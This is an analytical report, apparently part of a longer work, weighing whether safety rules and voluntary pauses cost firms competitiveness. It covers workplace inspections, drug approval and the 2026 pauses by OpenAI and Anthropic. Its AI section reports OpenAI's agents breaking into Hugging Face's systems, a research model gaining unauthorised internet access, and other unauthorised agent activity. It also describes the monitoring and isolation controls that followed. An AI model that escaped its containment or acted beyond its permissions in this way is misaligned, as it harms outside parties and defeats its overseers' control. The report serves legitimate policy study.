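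The harm from stopping Waymo now is easier to estimate. Waymo calculates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 45 a year. If half the miles were driven without passengers, and passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the number would be closer to 20. Either figure would rise as the fleet grew. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed an earlier set of Waymo's data, made a public-health case for the cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). A regulator considering a long suspension should take into account the injuries the cars would have prevented.

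Permit rules may not have been the main obstacle. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process when Herzberg died, so Uber did not have to wait for one before testing there. Uber's problems were its software and its management. The United States still has no national framework for driverless cars, as Frazier and Thierer complain, so companies must deal with each state separately. This adds paperwork, but it has also let them begin in the more permissive states.

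California requires permits, and its utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego, Sacramento and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in mid-August 2026. About two weeks later, Waymo announced its public opening in San Diego, along with openings in Denver and Tampa, where the commission has no authority. The permit requirement may have delayed the San Diego opening by weeks or months, but the city did not fall far behind the other two.

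Frazier and Thierer also apply the competitive argument to countries. They say China has caught up in driverless cars by treating them as a strategic industry, with national policies that leave room for local experiments. They name BYD, Huawei and Pony.ai as leading companies. They predict that more than 20% of the cars sold in China in 2030 will be driverless, but give no source for the forecast. They also give no crash rates for the Chinese companies, so their comparison cannot show whether China gained speed by accepting more accidents.

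A Chinese lead would also affect taxi services and car sales differently. A company operating in Beijing doesn't take passengers from Waymo in Los Angeles, and would need permission to compete in Los Angeles. But carmakers sell the same models in many countries, so experience gained on Chinese roads could help them win customers elsewhere. Waymo could therefore keep its local market while American carmakers lost foreign sales.

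## Studies of safety rules across many industries

Railways, reactors and airliners are famous cases because of their disasters, so they are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary safety rules. For better evidence, economists have studied inspections that regulators assigned at random, and have compared the forecast costs of many rules with what firms later spent. The results mostly go against the competitive argument for rules that limit machines and industrial processes, but give it more support where products need official approval before sale.

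### Inspections by lottery

Inspectors tend to visit a factory after a bad accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so a before-and-after comparison can make inspections look more useful than they are. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which avoided this problem.

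Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 inspected firms with 409 that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Each pair came from the same industry and region and had similar numbers of employees. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which would look like a rise in injuries. The last three rows of the table below come from Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, which has the same title.

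| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −17.7% to −2.1% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −51.3% to −8.3% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

About 18 of the inspected firms had gone out of business by 2006, compared with about 23 of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in injuries lasted at least five years.

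An inspected firm faced something close to a unilateral control, because its competitors were under the same rules but it had an inspector enforcing them. It does not seem to have lost jobs or customers as a result. The evidence on jobs is fairly strong, since the interval rules out a fall of more than about half a percent. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since the study cannot rule out an 8% loss, which would hurt most companies.

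The comparison also measures only the added effect of an inspection. If a rule raised costs equally at every factory in California, the inspected and uninspected firms would look the same, even if all of them were losing business to Nevada. Levine acknowledged that the method leaves out the effects of rules that firms obey whether or not they are inspected. The sample included only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

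The saving to employers was modest. Insurance claims averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% cut is worth about $6,600 a year. Levine put the total saving at $98,000 to $197,000 over five years by adding indirect costs such as lost production, but that range relies on business executives' survey estimates of those costs.

The same researchers later studied a federal lottery that chose which of 13,251 workplaces, among the most dangerous outside construction, to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports a much smaller effect. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, but a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. The trial found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

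Some workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected later anyway, which would hide part of the benefit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Inspections were cheap for the government on either estimate, at about $3,400 each, but that figure excludes anything employers spent on repairs.

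The effects of voluntary schemes are harder to judge. Firms in a federal programme for employers with good safety practices have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a below-average rate to join. Levine imagined 100 firms adopting a safety method that had no effect. Some would have fewer injuries by luck, and only those would qualify, so the programme's members would appear to have improved.

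### What rules cost compared with the forecasts

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, estimates the cost of a standard before issuing it. In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment looked back at eight standards to see what firms had done. It could compare costs for six. The rows use prices from different years, so amounts are comparable only within a row.

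| Standard | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were modernising their machinery |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by 1994 | Few smelters installed the required equipment |
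| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went further than the rule |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to different resins |
| Work platforms on tall buildings, 1989 | A saving of $1.7 million a year | From a saving of $0.6 million to a cost of $0.4 million | Developers put up fewer tall buildings |

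Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1, and opponents said the standard would threaten most of the industry's plants. OSHA gave the industry seven years to comply, but it did so in 18 months. Within a year, companies could buy a new process that stripped leftover gas from the plastic and also improved production.

The lead figure doesn't show that safety was cheap, because most smelters gave workers respirators and protective clothing instead of installing equipment to clean the air. Lead levels in workers' blood fell, partly because of environmental rules, but lead levels in the plants' air were still far above the legal limit more than fifteen years later.

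These were some of OSHA's most controversial standards, so the sample is not representative. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) collected 25 environmental and workplace rules that had detailed after-the-fact cost estimates. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error.

| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Undetermined |
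|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or risk reduced | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of reduction achieved | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The number of total-cost forecasts that were too low is six in the paper's abstract but two in its table and text. By the second count, forecasts of total cost were too high six times as often as too low. Part of the reason was that rules often achieved less than regulators expected. A rule that firms only half obey costs them less and protects fewer people. For OSHA's rules alone, the unit-cost forecast was too high in three cases, too low in two and accurate in three, which is no clear bias.

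The sample also includes the OSHA cases from the Office of Technology Assessment, so the two studies partly repeat each other. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits or congestion charges, which are rare in practice, and regulators overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. The study leaves out indirect costs such as discouraged investment and slower innovation, the losses most relevant to the competitive argument. In models of the whole American economy, these and similar effects make the long-run cost of regulation 30–50% higher than direct spending. Even with 50% added, the cost of the vinyl chloride rule would be less than half the forecast.

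Harrington and colleagues also describe how an industry's forecast of a rule's cost can turn out too high because its protests delay the rule. Firms predict that a proposed rule will ruin them, and the regulator postpones it. By the time the rule takes effect, engineers have found a cheaper way to comply. The forecast may have been about right for a rule that took effect immediately.

Occasionally the forecast was wrong. When the government considered a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers changed their practices and destroyed only three.

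Forecasts that safety rules will ruin an industry therefore deserve some scepticism. But even if the cost of positive train control had been overestimated as badly as the cost of the vinyl chloride rule, the true cost would still have been about five times the safety benefits.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, proposed in 1991 that environmental rules can push firms to innovate, and that the resulting savings can cover some or all of the cost of complying. The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, as it is now known, is only that rules encourage innovation, while the strong version is that well-designed rules make firms more competitive. If the strong version were generally true, the competitive argument would be wrong even about a firm that adopted safety controls when its rivals did not.

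Vinyl chloride fits the weak version well. Cotton dust is less clear, because cleaner air was partly a by-product of textile mills' desire for faster machines and lower labour costs. The mills might have bought much of the same equipment without the rule. Workers benefited greatly in either case, with crippling lung disease falling from 20% of the workforce to about 1%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

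One test of the strong version is how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar it reports spending on pollution control. A rise of more than a dollar means the rule has hidden costs, such as disrupted production, while a smaller rise means there are savings elsewhere. The rule pays for itself only if total costs stay level or fall. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of the steel industry that found increases of up to $12 and a study of 11 industries that found an increase of 80 cents. Even in the second study, firms recovered only a fifth of what they spent. These studies measured only costs, so they would miss any extra revenue from better products.

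A rule can also help one company at the expense of others. DuPont owned patents on several substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and some observers thought it accepted a phase-out of CFCs because it expected to gain market share. Such a gain would be weak evidence that the rule made the industry as a whole more competitive.

Accidents can redirect innovation without a new rule. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) studied medical scanners after news reports in late 2009 that CT scans had given some patients radiation overdoses. Compared with other medical devices, radiation equipment then attracted more patents for reducing the risk and more new products. Hospitals had become more interested in safety, so manufacturers could make money from it. This supports Senator Kelly's claim that safeguards can win customers, though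 in this case a scandal created the demand.

### Waiting for approval

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked before selling it. The law was passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) concluded that the cost of complying had greatly reduced innovation.

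Peltzman used the pattern of drug introductions before 1962 to predict what would have happened without the 1962 law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the agency, companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the change, and his model predicted 41 a year after it. They introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, 61% below the prediction. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

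The main weakness is that the study had to use a model, rather than a country without the law, to estimate what would have happened without it. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies as well as legislators, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Either could have reduced the number of new drugs even without the law. The law was also meant to keep out some of the missing drugs. But the number of new combinations of existing drugs, which were less likely to be important advances, fell by 68%, only slightly more than the number of drugs with new ingredients, so the law does not seem to have been very selective.

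According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, policy experts gave Peltzman's work and similar studies an "exceedingly chilly reception." The essay also concedes that there is no obvious way to settle whether regulators approve drugs too readily or reject them too often, because the answer depends partly on how people value different risks.

Approval can be much faster than it usually is. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic analysis, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Companies still had to submit their vaccines for review. Much of the harm from requiring prior approval may therefore come from the length of the wait.

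*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent longer in FDA review than the devices that followed it. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank once the agency had published clear guidelines. Smaller companies were also less likely to go first. A rule that applies to every firm can therefore still put the first applicant at a disadvantage, because that firm spends time helping the regulator work out what to require, and its rivals benefit from the result.

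A requirement for approval can even keep a safety device out of use. Power presses stamp parts out of sheet metal, and OSHA's rules required operators to start each stroke with a switch. In Western Europe, some presses used a sensor that started the stroke once the operator was clear, which was faster and appeared to be safer. OSHA allowed this system in 1988 on condition that an outside organisation certified each press and checked it regularly. It expected productivity savings of about $182 million a year, against costs of $49–77 million.

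Six years later, almost nobody in the United States was using it, even though the sensor was affordable. The approval process was unworkable because no outside organisation wanted to certify the presses. The expected fees were too low to justify the possible cost of lawsuits. Factories were starting to buy another type of sensor that did not need a certificate.

### Bans and data rules

A ban is less damaging if firms have time to find a substitute. In 1986, when American regulators first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. The 1986 estimate proved too high, although a 1988 revision was more accurate.

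Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, with almost no warning to users, because it objected to how OpenAI handled personal information. The service was unavailable there for about a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell sharply for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks. The study covers a very short period and an early version of the technology, and it measured losses to users but not whether OpenAI's rivals gained customers.

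The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, had a more lasting effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the law took effect, many apps left Google's app store and far fewer new ones appeared. The law applied to every developer serving European users, so competition from less careful rivals cannot easily explain the decline. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the researchers concluded that users had also lost valuable ones.

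### Sorting the results

The type of rule seems to matter more than whether it applied to everyone. The table leaves out the studies of cost forecasts that cover several types of rule.

| Type of rule | Whom it bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on machines and workplace exposure (Office of Technology Assessment) | All American firms in an industry | Costs usually below the forecast, with few closures due to the rules |
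| Random inspections to enforce such limits (Levine and colleagues) | Only the firms inspected | Fewer injuries and no detectable loss of jobs or sales |
| Prior approval of drugs (Peltzman) | All companies selling in the United States | Far fewer new drugs |
| Prior approval of medical devices (Stern) | All companies selling in the United States | A longer wait for the first of each kind |
| Sudden ban on one product (Kreitmeir and Raschky) | One company in one country | A brief drop in users' output |
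| Privacy law (Janssen and colleagues) | All developers serving European users | Fewer apps |
| Public alarm about accidents, without a new rule (Galasso and Luo) | Nobody | More innovation in safety |

This pattern is suggestive, but the studies cover different industries and periods. A new drug may harm thousands of people before anyone notices, while a factory can test a guard on one machine. Governments may choose approval or engineered limits according to the kind of danger, which could explain some of the difference between the two.

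Liability has mixed effects. It discouraged anyone from certifying power presses, but it also led hospitals to reduce ethylene oxide below the legal limit, because managers worried about lawsuits. The Mercatus Center argues that insurance costs, higher pay for dangerous jobs and the threat of lawsuits give employers much stronger reasons to prevent injuries than OSHA does. It puts the cost of workers' compensation insurance alone at nearly $72 billion in a year. That may be true, but the California firms already had those incentives, and an inspection still reduced their injuries. Like Knight Capital, some of them had probably overlooked improvements that were in their own interest.

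Few of these studies followed a firm that adopted a control while its rivals did not. The California lottery comes closest, but it involved fairly small improvements that customers would hardly have noticed. The studies also cover little foreign competition. The best example is lead smelting, where American firms sold into a world market and many of the smaller ones closed in the 1980s. Smelters were paying to meet new environmental rules as well as OSHA's standard, and the price of lead had collapsed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought many more would probably have closed if smelters had spent as much on compliance as OSHA originally expected.

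## AI developers that paused, delayed or loosened their safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work for safety reasons in 2026, although no law required it. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time. Because their rivals were free to carry on, these pauses were unilateral controls, which researchers could rarely observe in older industries. OpenAI says one of its pauses did hurt its competitive position, but it has not said by how much. Each OpenAI pause would use up at most about 15% of a three-month lead over rivals, while Anthropic's longer delay could use up nearly half.

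### What the policies promise

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This version of the competitive argument is about harm to the public rather than to shareholders. Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a forecast, not because it had lost customers during a pause.

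Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as safety requires, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation the competitive argument is about. The first promise may seldom apply, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

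GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that finding. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic can now admit a danger more easily, partly because doing so has fewer consequences.

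People who follow Anthropic disagreed about whether it had broken a promise. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on a copy of the post on another forum objected that if the commitment had always depended on rivals, the policy could have said so directly. The commenter has the better argument, because a company that reserves the right to change a promise has still made one, and outsiders will rely on the wording until it changes.

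In April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That commits Anthropic to very little, but it did delay a model in November.

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI set itself four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI would make all these judgements itself. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could give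 all of them a reason to lower their safeguards to slightly above the level of that release.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists what each company stopped. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks and the training system rewards good results.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
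| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January or later |
| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
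| Anthropic, by 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's summer pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited version of these runs fairly quickly, but many other workloads were still waiting for stronger security in mid-August. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

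The company was also worried about its next model, Astra, which seemed likely to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakob Pachocki described an urgent need to improve safety and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI paused even though he expected rivals to reach the same point. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

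OpenAI's new safeguards included several authority controls, such as isolating risky work from the internet so that a single failure would not let a model out. Staff had 30 minutes to show that a top-priority monitoring alert was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to stop the activity. But in September a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused again, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

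During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences, and they found unknown weaknesses, including one in widely used software outside the company. A developer that skipped such a pause would have saved the time but left those weaknesses in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By late October the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

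Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining a new model, and said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will start in January at the earliest. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model against theft and to work on its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company says it has already fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Builders of American nuclear plants paid heavily for changing work they had already done. Anthropic's changes should cost less because the company is making them before the most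 expensive stage begins.

The 14-day wait addresses a different danger. AI models already help to build their successors, and Amodei fears that this process could accelerate beyond human control. He compares a waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. It would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one, though Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. This interpretation is plausible because no rival has to wait.

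By early December OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for two months. Anthropic's delay was still in force, and Amodei had said he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

### How much of a lead a pause uses up

A developer that stops all work for two weeks loses two weeks of progress, which can be compared with the length of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the table, "a few months" is counted as three.

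| Pause | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer (14 days) | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI, September (11 days) | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic (6 weeks) | 46% | 23% | 12% |

OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and he is right when the rival is American, but six weeks would be only about a fifth of the seven-month gap that ChinaTalk gives for China. The loss would be smaller still if the later release also delayed the Chinese labs that learn from it.

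The percentages are upper bounds for the pauses themselves, because neither company stopped everything. OpenAI's summer pause covered one stage of training for one group of models, and its researchers continued smaller-scale training and evaluation. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Researchers can also use a pause to prepare better experiments, and new computers may arrive while they wait.

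The lasting controls could slow development more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the total supply is fixed, the company can do only five-sixths as much monitored work, which is like losing two months of it every year. OpenAI's overall progress would slow by less than a sixth, because it can buy more computers and monitored work is only part of what it does. But the monitoring will need the extra computing power for as long as it continues.

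A 14-day wait before staff can use each new model should slow Anthropic much less than a 14-day pause. Staff can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage could become important if models improve quickly, and UNN reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then be a greater disadvantage to a company that adopted the rule alone, since its rivals could use their newest models immediately.

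### Investors, customers and rivals

OpenAI has made the clearest claim that caution hurt a developer, saying on 30 November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as reported in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The claim is plausible, because an AI company's staff and computers are expensive even when they are idle. But OpenAI gave no audited figure for lost sales or customers, and it was also asking for rules that would bind its rivals, which gave it a reason to emphasise what it had already given up.

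The 11-day delay may have held back some releases, but OpenAI kept releasing products. Yicai also lists the early November launch of GPT-6 Cyber, another OpenAI model rated Critical for hacking ability, about five weeks after training restarted.

Anthropic's finances looked healthy. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in any initial public offering according to UA.News. The announcement of the delay came eleven days later, so it could not have influenced the investors who bought shares in the offering. It also cannot explain why the shares fell below their $83 offer price, which UNN dates to the week before the announcement. A share price is also an estimate of future profits, and is weak evidence of which customers have stayed or left.

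Growth at a cautious company would not show that its caution attracted customers. Customers may choose a model because it writes good code, and the market may be growing so fast that a company's sales can rise even as it loses market share. A successful company can also more easily afford to be careful, as Alphabet's money allowed Waymo to be patient. To show that safeguards attract business, researchers would have to find customers who chose the safer of two models similar in price and ability.

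Anthropic's rivals have kept releasing models. Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the latest, released on 18 November, ranks first on an independent index of coding ability. If Anthropic's hold on new releases lasts for months, customers could switch to models like these. The pretraining delay will take longer to affect sales, because the postponed model would not have reached customers by December anyway.

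So the premise that rivals do not share the burden holds here. It is too early to know whether customers will leave Anthropic because of the delay or how hard it would be to win them back. OpenAI's case provides a little more evidence, but it mainly shows that a company can survive pauses of two weeks or less.

### A race with two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond when a rival takes risks. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately.

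The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, so the average length was nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The probability was:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × (number of Unsafe rounds ÷ total rounds)

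The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules and the points for each round.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
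| One Unsafe round, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the higher risks, two players do much better if both stay Safe than if both are Unsafe. But a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest setting, and a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets almost nothing. If one player's Unsafe round leads the other to play Unsafe too, both can end up taking far more risk than either wanted.

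The researchers' two preregistered hypotheses both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants chose Unsafe substantially more often after a rival had done so. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher.

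The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title comes from this finding. When both participants in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step that one was ahead reduced that participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers did not account for each participant's first move. The pattern also does not seem to hold for people who had just chosen Unsafe.

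Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. All the participants faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without it. Real developers also have more than one rival, they have customers, regulators and reputations to consider, and their accidents can hurt people outside the race. OpenAI and Anthropic were both among the leading developers when they paused, which fits the idea that leaders take fewer risks, but two companies are too few to test it.

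### A model with three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model that includes the harm to others that the experiment left out. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the technology safe. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, so each lab takes into account only about a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

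Under Gan's main assumptions, three racing labs take 18 months to go from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the chance only to 53.6%.

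In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the extra risk from racing when he starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest before making each lab count the full danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share averages 65% across both orders of making these two changes. If he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

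In this model, one lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race in the model. It requires safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.

These results depend heavily on what Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and he calls them illustrative. He also set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce a race at that speed, but it cannot prove that labs are in such a race. The labs' payoffs don't depend on customers, so the model cannot show whether caution drives customers away.

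The common rule is also far more drastic than any of the 2026 pauses. By Gan's formula for arrival times, taking 69 months would mean cutting research from half of a lab's computing power to well under 1%. By contrast, a lab that stopped research for two weeks at the start of the 18 months would finish only about five days late, because it would do the missed work later with more computers and better AI. The same pause at the very end would delay the lab by the full two weeks.

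### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

In September 2026, Amodei argued in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow down enough for safety to keep up. The second part, published with the announcement of Anthropic's delay, sets out five principles for federal legislation. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, independent assessors would work inside the companies, and a regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous.

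Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that leading labs can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and then shut newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker, which reports his comments, is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, but it is reasonable to worry about what economists call regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

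OpenAI addressed the objection in its own proposal on the same day. It wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold of ability, so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI also said common rules should not create a monopoly, because competition encourages innovation and gives users a choice. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Legislators may still write the rules differently.

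The effect on newcomers would depend on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any before would restrain the leading developer and give followers time to catch up. A licence or an expensive test would favour established companies, as fixed costs usually do. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model today can probably afford the legal costs too. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a rule with a fixed computing threshold could eventually cover much smaller companies unless the government raised the threshold.

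Anthropic accepted a delay to pretraining before any law required one. If it wanted only to burden its competitors, it could have lobbied for the rules and still started pretraining in November as planned. The delay does not prove that its motives are pure, since a company can benefit from looking responsible. But a rule can serve the public even when its supporters act in their own interest, as the railroad safety law of 1893 did.

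## AI agents at work: what permissions and approvals cost

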